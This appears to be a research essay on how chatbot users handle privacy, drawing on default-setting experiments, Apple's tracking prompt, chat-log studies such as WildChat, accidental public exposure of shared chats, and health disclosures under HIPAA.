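Surveys can't show how many people would choose differently if the default were reversed. Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse tested this in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002). People who had completed an online health survey saw a box beside the words "Notify me about more health surveys". The box was empty for one group and already ticked for another. Two other groups saw the same box with the opposite wording, "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys".

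| Wording beside the box | Agreed when the default was no contact | Agreed when the default was contact |
|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | 48% | 74% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | 69% | 96% |

In each row, everyone read the same words and could change the answer with one click. Changing the default alone shifted the answers of about a quarter of the participants, and changing the wording shifted roughly another fifth. Together, the two changes could raise agreement from about half of the participants to nearly all of them without altering what they were agreeing to.

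Claude's pop-up also combined a default that favoured Anthropic with encouraging wording. The experiment suggests that both would have raised the number of people who agreed, but it doesn't show by how much. People may pay more attention to a question about years of private conversations than to one about health survey emails, which are at worst a minor nuisance. But they may pay less if they are in a hurry to ask Claude something.

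Defaults matter in many other settings. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 experiments and found an average effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for such a small change. The effect varied widely, and in some experiments the default made little or no difference, so it is risky to assume a particular figure for chatbots.

### Why people leave defaults alone

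Effort may partly explain why some ChatGPT users don't opt out, since they have to look for the setting. It can't explain much for Claude users, who could refuse with one extra tap in a pop-up.

Inattention is a more likely explanation. The pop-up appeared when people opened Claude to do something else, and the large button was the quickest way to close it. Some probably never saw the switch. Anthropic could check this by asking the same users again a few weeks later, with neither answer preselected. People who chose deliberately should repeat their choice, while people who missed the question should often give a different answer.

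Users may also treat a default as a recommendation, assuming that the company has chosen the sensible setting or the one that most people use. This should influence people who trust the company much more than people who don't. The American participants had little confidence in chatbots' handling of data, so this effect probably explains less here than it would for a pension plan chosen by an employer.

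People also tend to keep what they already have, as the shoppers in the gift card experiment did. That tendency should have made Claude's users reluctant to give up their existing protection, but the pop-up showed the switch already on, so training looked like the existing setting. A pop-up that began "We do not currently train on your chats" and asked permission to start might have produced a different result.

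The privacy calculus, by contrast, explains little. The woman who pastes in her hospital letter gets an explanation in return, but she gets almost nothing for allowing training, because one person's chats make no noticeable difference to the next model and she can use that model even if she refuses. Anthropic doesn't name any feature that users lose by opting out. Anyone who weighed the risks against the benefits and saw even a small risk in training should therefore have turned it off. People who knowingly left it on must have seen practically no risk or wanted to help.

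### What people choose when Apple makes them answer

Apple's tracking prompt is the largest example of a privacy question with no preselected answer. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have needed the user's permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites. The user sees two buttons of equal size, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and must press one to continue. Before then, apps could use the phone's advertising identifier unless the owner had found a setting to block it, and only a minority had.

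Published rates of agreement vary widely. The analytics company Flurry put the US rate at about 4% in the first weeks. AppsFlyer, which measures mobile ad performance, reported 46% in 2022 among people who had seen the prompt. Its competitor Adjust put the worldwide average at about 35% in early 2025.

Differences in counting explain some of this spread. iPhone owners can block all such requests in advance. If 20 of 100 owners do this and 36 of the other 80 press "Allow", the rate is 45% of the people who saw the prompt but 36% of all owners. The rate also depends on which apps are sampled, because developers decide when to ask, and some first show their own screen encouraging people to accept. Developers who expect most people to refuse may not ask at all, so the statistics leave out those likely refusals.

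On any of these counts, more than half of users refuse. Most of them had presumably done nothing to stop tracking when they had to find the setting themselves, and so many people probably didn't change their minds about privacy in the spring of 2021. Their earlier inaction was therefore a poor guide to what they wanted. Publicity about the new prompt may have influenced some of them, and so may its wording. Apple's standard text uses the unflattering verb "track" and doesn't mention any benefit, whereas Anthropic's began with an invitation to help.

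The refusal rate for tracking can't be applied to training on chats. Tracking sends information about a person between companies, while training usually keeps it within the company she gave it to, and the UK users were far more worried about companies selling predictions about them than about training. A neutral prompt about training would probably get more agreement than Apple's tracking prompt. It would probably also get a higher refusal rate than the 7% opt-out rate in the UK survey, if only because everyone would know they had a choice.

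Adjust found that about a third of Apple users still allow tracking when they can refuse with a single tap and lose nothing in the app. This also suggests that some people wouldn't protect their privacy even if companies made it easy.

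## What people type: evidence from chat logs and exposed chats

Claude's training switch and Apple's tracking prompt concern data that a company could already collect. Chatbot users also make an earlier choice about what to type. Surveys measure this choice poorly because people forget what they wrote and may not want to admit it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people underreport their use of AI because they worry how it looks. A chat log stores the conversation's text, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty.

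Logs can mislead in other ways. They don't show what people left out, so a researcher who reads "my boss" can't tell whether the user considered giving a name. They rarely come with any measure of how worried the user was about privacy. Researchers also see only the logs that somebody has released, and people who release their chats may be less cautious than others. But people who knew about the release while typing may have been more cautious than usual.

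### WildChat and the details people paste in

WildChat is a public collection that began with one million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the models behind ChatGPT. Its creators offered a free online chatbot that people could use without an account if they agreed to have their chats published. Users had to consent twice, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026).

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of personal disclosure in these logs. It points out that WildChat may have attracted people with something to hide. Someone who wanted erotic stories or a way around OpenAI's rules could use it without risking a ban. Other users may have held back because they remembered that strangers would read their chats, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

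The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, taking at most one from each IP address so that heavy users would not dominate. GPT-4 labelled each conversation by task, such as translation, and by sensitive topic, such as health. The researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with almost nine in ten of its labels. A Microsoft tool searched for personally identifiable information, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.

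A detection tool found personal information in more than 70% of WildChat conversations, even though the dataset's creators had already run software to remove it. Most of this was names of people and organisations. Email and street addresses were among the least common types. The share of conversations containing a person's name varied widely by task.

| Task | Conversations containing a person's name |
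|---|---|
| Writing stories and scripts | 89% |
| Personal advice | 63% |
| Summarising | 60% |
| Editing text | 54% |
| Translation | 48% |
| Writing emails and other messages | 46% |
| Explanations and practical advice | 27% |
| Editing and debugging code | 16% |

The top row shows why the 70% figure overstates disclosure. Most names in stories presumably belong to invented characters, but a user may write a real friend into a plot, and software can't easily tell which names are real. For this reason, *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), which uses an AI prompt to find personal details in WildChat, limits the search to facts about the users themselves.

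Mireshghallah and colleagues were surprised by the figures for translation and code. In these tasks, people often paste in existing text and focus on the language or the bug. One programmer pasted code with the author's full name and work email address in a comment at the top. Another left in an access token, which works like a password for a piece of software. Someone else pasted a business message that named a negotiator and the price he had accepted.

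If users didn't notice these details, we can't infer much from their disclosures about how much they value privacy. The privacy calculus can't explain the disclosures either, because people can't weigh the risk of sharing something they overlooked. But the logs don't show whether users noticed, and some probably did. Someone who pastes in her own letter for translation, for example, probably knows that her name is at the bottom.

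The tool also missed sensitive messages that named nobody, such as a question about how much cannabis to put in a drink. Almost 15% of conversations mentioned a sensitive matter of this kind, according to Mireshghallah and colleagues. That figure depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. Their full list includes education, which alone came up in 30% of conversations, and quoted code, in about 20%. Sexual content appeared in 6%, healthcare in 4%, personal relationships in 3%, and emotions and mental health in 2%. Intimate disclosures were a small part of what people typed into WildChat, at least in 2023 and early 2024.

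### Complete histories from 2026

WildChat contains little from most of its users. In a later version with 4.7 million chats, about 95% of users had only one conversation. More recent studies use complete ChatGPT histories, which people can download and give to researchers.

Karnam and colleagues collected ChatGPT histories from 300 people in the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain, with about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants had generally typed their messages without knowing that researchers would read them, so the study had little effect on what they wrote. But each agreed to hand over years of conversations for $5, and anyone with an embarrassing history could refuse or delete the worst chats first. The researchers also required at least 100 conversations, which excluded people who rarely used ChatGPT.

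GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, found personal data in 35% of the conversations and 22% of individual exchanges. When people checked a sample of its labels, 79% were right. More than half of the conversations about job searches and drafting emails contained personal data, about the same share as for health and mental health. It is hard to get help with a CV without disclosing a work history. Participants disclosed personal data in over 35% of exchanges when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they treated it as an adviser or assistant.

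The share of participants who revealed something personal rose from 60–70% early in the data to over 90% after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Karnam and colleagues suggest that people may have come to trust the system more.

They may also have used it more. Suppose each conversation has a constant 35% chance of containing personal data. The chance that someone discloses at least once in n conversations is then 1 − 0.65ⁿ, which is 73% for three conversations and 92% for six. Doubling the number of conversations could therefore produce about the observed rise even if nobody became more open. Heavier use could also explain why participants disclosed a wider variety of personal data over time.

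A second collection of chat histories fits this simpler explanation. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. On average, the first half of a person's history contained 52% of their disclosures. If people disclosed more as they grew to trust ChatGPT, the second half should have contained more. This is only indirect evidence about the American and European participants, who may have behaved differently.

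The three studies measured different things, so their rates can't show whether disclosure has risen or fallen since WildChat. The 70% is the share of conversations containing any name or similar detail, even a fictional one. The 35% is the share containing the user's personal data as EU law defines it. Zaman and Garimella counted single messages, and their list of personal information includes habits and moods.

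People in Zaman and Garimella's study rarely stated basic facts about themselves. Of the messages with personal information, 25% concerned work or education and 19% concerned lifestyle and habits, while only 1.5% gave an age and 0.3% a gender. But users' other messages can reveal such facts. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves directly, then asked an AI model to guess users' gender and country from the rest. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and the country of 95% of the Indians but only 53% of the Pakistanis. It often treated technical skill as a sign that a user was male or Western.

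A user who cuts her age and home town from a message may therefore still reveal them, or lead a company to a wrong conclusion about her. Memory features can also bring a detail into later conversations when she didn't intend it. Zaman and Hoque (*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, 2026) found health details in 21% of conversations in the same collection of histories. They also report that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of its memory entries without an explicit request from the user.

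### What users thought ChatGPT did with their words

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combines chat logs with interviews to study why people disclose personal information. The logs came from ShareGPT, a browser extension for sharing ChatGPT conversations, and date from late 2022 and early 2023. Users chose which chats to share, but they may not have expected the extension's website to display them publicly.

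The researchers read 200 chats in which software had detected personal information, and found that only 106 contained any. In the others, the software had mistaken one kind of number for another, or flagged celebrities and made-up examples. This error rate is another reason to treat automated counts with caution, although Mireshghallah and colleagues used a different tool.

Many of the 106 chats exposed somebody other than the user. One person pasted in an email exchange about poor living conditions, including the name, email address and phone number of the staff member handling the complaint. Some people revealed more as a conversation went on. One user, who had asked ChatGPT to act as a therapist, gave more specific details with each round of advice. Others took precautions, including a user who wanted help with messages from patients and had replaced every patient's name with a placeholder.

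In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT. They asked each person to bring at least three real conversations and to draw what happened to a message after it was sent. The most private material is probably missing, because participants could remove anything they did not want the researchers to see, and one person who worried about sharing sensitive data withdrew before the interview.

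Four participants saw the process as a kind of magic in which a message went in and an answer came out. Eight thought that ChatGPT searched the internet or a database for keywords and combined the results. Only six, all with technical backgrounds, described a trained model that produces an answer word by word. Chatbots can now search the web, so the second explanation is less wrong than it was in 2023, but it still omits the trained model that produces the answer.

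Participants were also divided about how their messages might improve ChatGPT. Ten thought the company could use them as training data. Eight thought it used them only to judge whether an answer had been good. One of the eight could not see how the zip code she had typed could affect a later answer to somebody else. People who thought messages were used only to judge answers had little reason to worry about a model memorising their details.

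Only three of the 19 interviewees raised the risk of memorisation themselves. When the interviewers explained it to the other 16, four became more concerned, and three of those said they might share less in future. Most of the rest said they had not shared anything sensitive, or found the risk too abstract. Ignorance therefore explains part of what people disclose, but in this small group the explanation did not change most people's views.

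Participants described a trade-off between privacy and useful answers. Eight accepted the risk to get the benefit, including the man who called it "a fair game". Five avoided some tasks. One of them wanted financial advice but did not feel comfortable giving his family's income. He asked a general question, got a less useful answer and gave up.

Most people looked for something in between. Fifteen of the 19 altered what they typed in some way:

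- One woman gave a false weight when she asked for a diet plan, and named a different college from the one she had attended.
- Two people removed personal details from emails before asking ChatGPT to edit them, then put the details back afterwards.
- A researcher pasted in an unpublished paper a sentence or so at a time, so that ChatGPT would not have the whole text.

These efforts are almost impossible to detect in a chat log. A reader usually can't tell whether a stated weight is false or a name was left out on purpose. A study that only counts disclosures will miss this caution and make people seem less concerned than they are. The interviews have the opposite weakness, because people may have exaggerated their caution in front of a researcher.

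Nine participants were also resigned, saying their information was already available on social media or in official databases. Several of them still altered their messages, so people can evidently feel resigned about their data in general and still guard particular details.

More recent evidence supports the idea that users judge each detail by whether the task needs it. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students thought aloud while using a chatbot. They tended to disclose sensitive information when they thought it would matter to the answer, and the effort of removing it also affected what they did. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ngong and colleagues in which even "privacy conscious" participants often disclosed sensitive information indirectly.

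### A chatbot that came with a promise of anonymity

People who share personal information with a commercial chatbot may trust the company, have forgotten the risk or not care. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the risk and see what people did. They built their own chatbot at Queen Mary University of London and promised to store participants' answers locally, anonymise them and not send them to any outside AI company.

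The 41 participants answered at least ten questions from the chatbot and ten on an ordinary online form. The topics were their pet, their graduation and their morning routine, and each person had a different topic in each format. Some answers to these harmless-sounding questions have security value. A pet's name is a common password, and a university and graduation year can help identify someone. Participants could always reply "I prefer not to say".

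The researchers scored each answer from 0, for revealing nothing, to 2, for revealing more than the question asked. Over ten questions, participants averaged 15 points with the chatbot and 12 on the form, a statistically significant difference. Their chatbot answers were also at least 50% longer.

This is weaker evidence of oversharing than it seems. A bare answer scored 1, but a reply such as "no, not at all" scored 1.5 because it was slightly fuller. People write in sentences when they chat, so part of the difference may be politeness. The number of identifying details also didn't rise consistently. On the topic of graduation, which had the most questions that could identify someone, participants gave an average of 2.0 identifying details on the form and 0.6 to the chatbot.

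Participants knew of two out of three listed privacy risks on average. But when asked why sharing information with a chatbot could be risky, only 11 of the 41 mentioned that chatbots store and use data, and only six mentioned that sharing could reveal someone's identity. About 90% took some step to protect themselves online, such as using private browsing or complex passwords, but 12 people (29%) took none with chatbots. Nine of those 12 were under 30. The most common precaution with chatbots was leaving out identifying details, which 11 people mentioned.

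Ive and colleagues compared what people said they usually did with how they behaved in the experiment. Of the 12 who said they normally gave chatbots little information or disguised who they were, five gave short, guarded answers, four answered openly, and three switched between the two. The researchers link this to the privacy paradox, especially because some of the open answers came from people who seemed to know a lot about privacy.

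A careful person has good reason to be more open when a university promises to protect her answers. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity predicts this, since the recipient of the information and the terms for sharing it have changed. The behaviour would be paradoxical only if the same people were equally open with a company they distrusted. The experiment could not test this because it had no comparison group without the promise. The five who stayed guarded may have been cautious from habit or may not have believed the promise.

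The sample also limits what the study can show. Participants came mainly from computer science, most were men, and they knew the study was about privacy. Ive and colleagues think such people are probably more aware of the risks than most chatbot users.

### Meta AI's public feed

Most people in these studies had agreed to let researchers read what they typed, but ShareGPT's users had not. In 2025, two groups of users published conversations that many of them had meant to keep private.

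Meta released a separate app for its assistant, Meta AI, in late April 2025, with a public "Discover" feed. The company described the feed as a place to "explore how others are using AI" (The Week, 2025). By June, reporters were finding very personal conversations there. SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025) reports that these included home addresses and information about court cases. The feed also contained confessions and medical information.

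Chats in the Meta AI app were private unless the user shared them. Some people seemed to think that the "Share" button saved a chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025). When the programmer Simon Willison looked at the app in August 2025, the sharing screen had an option called "Post to feed", with the note "so anyone can see it and engage". He calls this wording clear in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* (2025), but warns that Meta may have changed it since the first reports, so users in June may have seen something different.

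Meta said that chats appeared in the feed only if a person actively chose to share them, DIGIT reported. The number of accidental posts is unknown. In its petition *Meta*, the Mozilla Foundation called on the company to publish the number and to shut the feed down until it had better protections. In a version updated in July 2025, the foundation instead asked Meta to make its sharing prompts clearer and to notify people who had posted publicly. It also suggested using the phone's standard sharing menu, which people already understand. The feed was still on the app's opening screen in August.

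### ChatGPT links in Google results

ChatGPT users could share a conversation by creating a link to it. In 2025, OpenAI added a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable" to the screen that appeared with the link, with "Allows it to be shown in web searches" in smaller text underneath. The box was unticked by default, so a chat could reach Google through this option only if the user created a link and then ticked the box.

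Willison argues that people could still misunderstand the option. "Discoverable" is a technical term, and "web searches" might suggest a search of the user's own chats. Many people click through any box that is in their way. Hardly anyone who sends a chat to a friend also wants it on Google, so a sensible user might not have taken the option literally. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's website said shared links were "not designed to show up in public search results".

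Estimates of the number of exposed chats grew as people looked further. Fortune (2025) reported an early count of over 4,500. A researcher later collected a much larger set, described in 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) and 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describe others found in the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages.

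| Shared chats | Where they were | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 4,500 | Google, ChatGPT only | Fortune |
| Nearly 100,000 | Google, ChatGPT only | 404 Media |
| 110,000 | Internet Archive, ChatGPT only | Digital Digging |
| More than 130,000 | Internet Archive, several assistants | 404 Media |

The sets probably overlap, so their figures can't be added together. They are also tiny compared with ChatGPT's total use. Willison put ChatGPT's users at over a billion, so even if each of the 100,000 chats came from a different person, they would cover at most one user in 10,000.

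The contents ranged from confidential contracts and relationship problems to requests for LinkedIn posts. OpenAI removed the option at the end of July 2025. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment that created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". The company also began working with search engines to remove the chats, but copies remained in the Internet Archive.

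In July 2026, shared Claude conversations appeared in Google results, and some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, according to Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*. Anthropic said that it doesn't give search engines lists of shared chats and that anyone who shares a conversation makes it public. The links soon disappeared from Google, but many still worked for anyone who had them. Similar incidents had earlier affected Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok.

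There is no good evidence that the exposures of 2025 changed how people used assistants. Karnam and colleagues collected chat histories covering the months before and after, but did not compare the two periods. The Claude incident suggests that some people still didn't know what a shared link does after a year of publicity, although some of those chats may have been older than the publicity. The incident can't show whether people had become more careful on average.

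### Can an accident reveal a preference?

Economists infer a preference when someone picks one available option over another, but this works only if the person understood the options. If a user clicked "Share" thinking that it saved her chat, her click suggests that the button was unclear and doesn't show that she preferred publication to privacy.

Meta replied that people had chosen to share, which assumes that a click is enough to show intent. That argument is somewhat persuasive if the wording in June was as plain as the wording Willison saw in August, and some people surely did post on purpose. But reporters had to infer from the content who had posted by mistake. That inference is fairly safe for a home address next to details of a court case, but much less so for a confession, since people publish confessions on internet forums every day.

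OpenAI's case is harder to judge, because its users had to tick a box that mentioned web searches. Anyone who read and understood the text revealed a preference, or at least a lack of objection. But the company concluded that too many people could tick the box by accident, even though it had reason to blame its users instead. People whose chats reached the Internet Archive may never have seen a warning. According to Digital Digging, clicking "share" was enough, and they thought they were making a temporary link for a friend or colleague.

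A better test would be to tell each person that their chat was public and offer to remove it with one click. Those who left it up would reveal a preference. Mozilla asked Meta to notify its users, which would have come close to this test.

The exposed chats show only that people were willing to type these things to an assistant and, in many cases, to show them to one other person. Someone can do that and still value privacy, just as they can when they tell a secret to a friend. Any conflict would depend on what these people thought the company itself might do with the chat, and neither the feed nor the search results show what they thought.

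## Health and emotional problems shared with chatbots

Pollsters have asked the same people about their privacy worries and about what health information they gave a chatbot, and chat logs rarely allow that comparison. Health is also a hard case for people who say they care about privacy, because few facts are more sensitive than a diagnosis, but someone who is ill or frightened wants an answer at once.

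### Use, comfort and concern

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. About half used chatbots, and 34% used one for at least one of eight health reasons. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the share of chatbot users who had each reason.

| Health reason for using a chatbot | Share of chatbot users |
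|---|---|
| Getting health information quickly | 55% |
| Finding out what is causing symptoms | 50% |
| Getting information about treatments | 44% |
| Getting health information at little or no cost | 43% |
| Learning more about a doctor's diagnosis | 42% |
| Understanding lab results | 39% |
| Getting information they are uncomfortable talking about | 35% |
| Deciding whether to see a doctor | 29% |

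Of the health users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. They were more divided about giving a chatbot personal information about their health, with 29% saying they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable.

The uncomfortable 26% may be acting consistently with their feelings, because Pew asked how comfortable they "would" be sharing information, not whether they had ever shared any. A user can ask how doctors treat shingles without mentioning that she has it. Asking what is causing a rash is harder to do without describing the rash, and 25% of adults use chatbots for questions about symptoms. Another 9% use them only for other health reasons. The uncomfortable users also make up about 9% of adults, so they could all be in that second group,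 and the totals don't prove that any of them has described a symptom to a chatbot.

KFF's *Poll* (2026) comes closer to testing whether people's privacy concerns match their behaviour, because it asked about both for the same practice. KFF, a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 American adults in late February and early March. It found that 13% had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to an AI tool. Of all adults, 77% were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, compared with 65% of those who had uploaded theirs.

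These three percentages are enough to work out how concern and uploading went together.

| | Had uploaded medical information | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 8.5% of adults | 68.5% |
| Not concerned | 4.5% | 18.5% |

Concerned adults were roughly half as likely as others to have uploaded medical information (about 11% compared with about 20%). Yet the correlation between concern and uploading is only about −0.11, close to the −0.13 that Baruh and colleagues found between concern and information sharing across many studies. The correlation is weak despite the sizeable difference in behaviour because most people in both groups had never uploaded medical information.

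KFF probably had fewer than 200 uploaders in its sample, so the 65% could be off by seven points or more. Some people may also have become less concerned after uploading information without any bad result. Still, roughly one American adult in 12 appears to have given an AI tool medical information while worrying about privacy.

### What people believed when they confided in a chatbot

In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American adults who used a general-purpose chatbot, usually ChatGPT, for mental health support at least once a month (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material and raised the subject only after participants had described how they used the chatbot.

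Seven of the 21 people believed that health privacy laws protected their conversations. One woman had always signed confidentiality documents with her therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms included similar protections. Confiding in a chatbot was consistent with these people's concern for privacy, because they expected the rules of a therapist's office to apply to a conversation that felt like therapy. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity would predict that expectation, but the rules did not apply.

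Across the whole group, 13 people worried about employers, insurers or other outsiders getting hold of their chats, and five worried about hackers. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how the company stored or used what they wrote. None wanted to stop using the chatbot.

Ten participants tried to protect themselves, mostly by leaving out names and dates or disguising their situation. An older woman asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old character in a book, then discussed her own problems as if they were the character's. Eleven took no precautions. Five of these thought precautions were pointless, including one who said "I can't stop it anyway". Five hoped their data would help other people, and seven accepted that harm was possible but wanted relief now. Some gave more than one of these reasons, so the same person can feel resigned about privacy and also put immediate benefits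 first.

Some participants considered emotional problems less sensitive than financial details. One man feared hackers getting his credit card number but not the details of his struggle with his weight. Kwesi and colleagues regard this as a mistake and call it "intangible vulnerability", meaning that people recognise a disclosure as personal but can't picture how anyone would use it against them. The participants' view is partly sensible, because a thief can spend money with a stolen card number but has little use for information about a stranger's emotional problems. An employer or insurer might have more use for it, but participants who feared employers and insurers seldom did anything to protect themselves, whereas those who feared hackers often left out identifying details.

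### Why people gave advice they didn't follow

Participants often said other users should read privacy policies and adjust their settings, but 13 of the 21 had never read a policy themselves. About half had not changed basic privacy settings, including, in some cases, settings they said would make them more comfortable.

Following the advice to read privacy policies takes time and may achieve little. Ten participants found the policies burdensome or uninformative, and one complained that they tend to run to 18 pages. Another said she probably wouldn't notice anything suspicious even if she read one. Someone in distress is even less likely to read one carefully.

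Changing a setting takes much less effort than reading a policy, but according to Kwesi and colleagues, people left their settings unchanged partly because they didn't know the settings existed. A person can honestly recommend checking the settings without knowing what they are.

How people protect their details also seems to depend on whom they hold responsible for protecting data. Eleven participants thought companies were mainly responsible, six thought users were, and four thought the government was. People who held users responsible tended to disguise more of their details. Someone who believes that protecting her chats is the company's job may still tell a friend to be careful.

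The interview may have widened the gap. The researchers asked about users' responsibilities after discussing privacy with participants for some time, and recommending caution is the socially acceptable answer. They also don't report how many participants gave such advice, so the size of the gap is unknown.

### Which rules protect a hospital letter

The main American health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It covers healthcare providers, health plans and the clearinghouses that process their data, along with "business associates", the companies that handle patient data on their behalf. Before a hospital sends patient data to an AI company, the two must sign a contract in which the company agrees to safeguard it, according to *AI Chatbots and HIPAA*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Hart. Federal officials can investigate violations and impose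 penalties (MedCity News, 2026).

A patient isn't a healthcare provider, so HIPAA doesn't restrict what she does with her own letter, and it generally doesn't protect the letter once it's in her chatbot account. Whether HIPAA covers a company handling her information depends on whom the company is working for. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Privacy Please* (2018) describes how federal officials applied this test to an app for managing a chronic illness. The app sent a patient's information to her doctor, and its developer had an agreement with the doctor to allow this. HIPAA still did not cover the developer, because it was handling the data for the patient.

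When a patient pastes a hospital letter into ChatGPT, HIPAA still covers the copy in the hospital's files but not the one she pasted. If her doctor summarised the same letter with a business version of ChatGPT under the required contract, HIPAA would apply, even if the AI model were identical.

Companies' language can obscure whether HIPAA protects the health information people share with chatbots. In CyberScoop's *Your AI doctor doesn’t have to follow the same privacy rules*, experts say that HIPAA almost certainly doesn't cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google when they offer health tools to consumers. Yet Anthropic describes Claude for Healthcare as "built on HIPAA-ready infrastructure", which a consumer could easily take as a legal guarantee. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told CyberScoop that no general federal rule stops companies from selling data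 brokers health information that HIPAA doesn't cover.

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) that laws in Washington state and Nevada may cover health data that users give it. It also promises not to sell users' personal data, though it may disclose data to meet a legal obligation or as part of a business deal. Hackers often target hospitals, and HIPAA can't prevent every breach, but it does require hospitals to protect patient data and to notify patients after certain breaches. Chatbot users depend much more on the company's voluntary promises.

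### What the new health features promise

Several companies launched features in 2026 that let people connect medical records to an assistant. In January, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health as a separate space with extra protection, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar space in Microsoft's assistant, with encryption and strict limits on access. In July, OpenAI replaced its separate space with a feature that can draw on connected records in any chat (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI, 2026).

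| Date in 2026 | Feature | The company's position on training |
|---|---|---|
| January | ChatGPT Health | No training on conversations in the health space |
| March | Copilot Health | No training on information in the health space |
| July | Health in ChatGPT | No training on connected records or on conversations that use them, whatever the user's setting |
| November | Health in ChatGPT, updated notice | No training on connected records, but possible training on conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's setting |

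OpenAI had narrowed its promise by 19 November. In July, a user's conversations about her connected records stayed out of training even if she left ChatGPT's general training setting on. Under the November notice, OpenAI may train on those conversations, including material derived from the records, unless she turns the setting off. If she asks ChatGPT to explain a blood test, its answer may well include the result, so protecting only the original record leaves much of the information in it unprotected.

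OpenAI says it may give additional notice of material changes. A user who connected her records in July because of the original promise might not know that she now has a setting to switch off. This can happen when users rely on a company's terms, which the company can revise far more easily than Congress can revise a law.

The protection also depended on people remembering to use the original space, so it missed many of the conversations it was meant for. Among those with access, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside that space, according to OpenAI. This doesn't show that they were indifferent to privacy, because health comes up in the middle of other conversations. Someone with a nut allergy who asks for a recipe, for example, may not think of that as a health conversation.

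### Cost, speed and the hours when clinics are closed

The most sympathetic explanation for why people tell a chatbot about an illness is that they lack alternatives. About half of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed said that they couldn't afford or otherwise get professional help. One was a student with a part-time job who needed a counsellor but didn't have the money. Another was a transgender woman in a rural area with few therapists nearby, no friends at the time, and a family that didn't understand what she was going through.

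In national polls, fewer people give such reasons. Among people who used AI for health in a KFF poll, 19% said the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason and 18% said the same of having no regular doctor or being unable to get an appointment, so at most 37% cited either. Among users under 30, 29% cited cost and 38% cited access. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 27% of people who had recently used AI for health information did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, but only 14% were unable to.

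Speed was a much more common reason. In KFF's poll, 65% named quick or immediate information as a major reason for using AI. An assistant principal interviewed by PBS, who sometimes works 70-hour weeks, uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether a health complaint is worth taking time off work for an appointment.

Chatbots are also available at night. According to Sacra's *OpenAI Isolates Health Chats*, OpenAI found that many health conversations take place outside clinic hours. But about 60% of a person's waking hours fall outside a 45-hour clinic week, so many conversations would happen then even if people paid no attention to opening times. One interviewee spoke directly about availability, saying she had few friends but ChatGPT was there whenever she needed it.

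When people without affordable care tell a chatbot about their problems, their disclosure is very weak evidence of how much they value privacy. The privacy calculus, in which people weigh the benefits of disclosure against its risks, better fits the larger group who could see a doctor but prefer a faster answer.

### Privacy from people and privacy from companies

Some people turn to a chatbot because they want privacy. In KFF's poll, 36% of those who used AI for health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. One of the interviewees preferred to discuss traumatic experiences with ChatGPT because "it's not gonna judge me". The man who struggled with his weight did not want to burden his wife with it.

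In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults, which ran from 17 to 27 June 2026, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The share was 43% among parents with children at home and 25% among users without.

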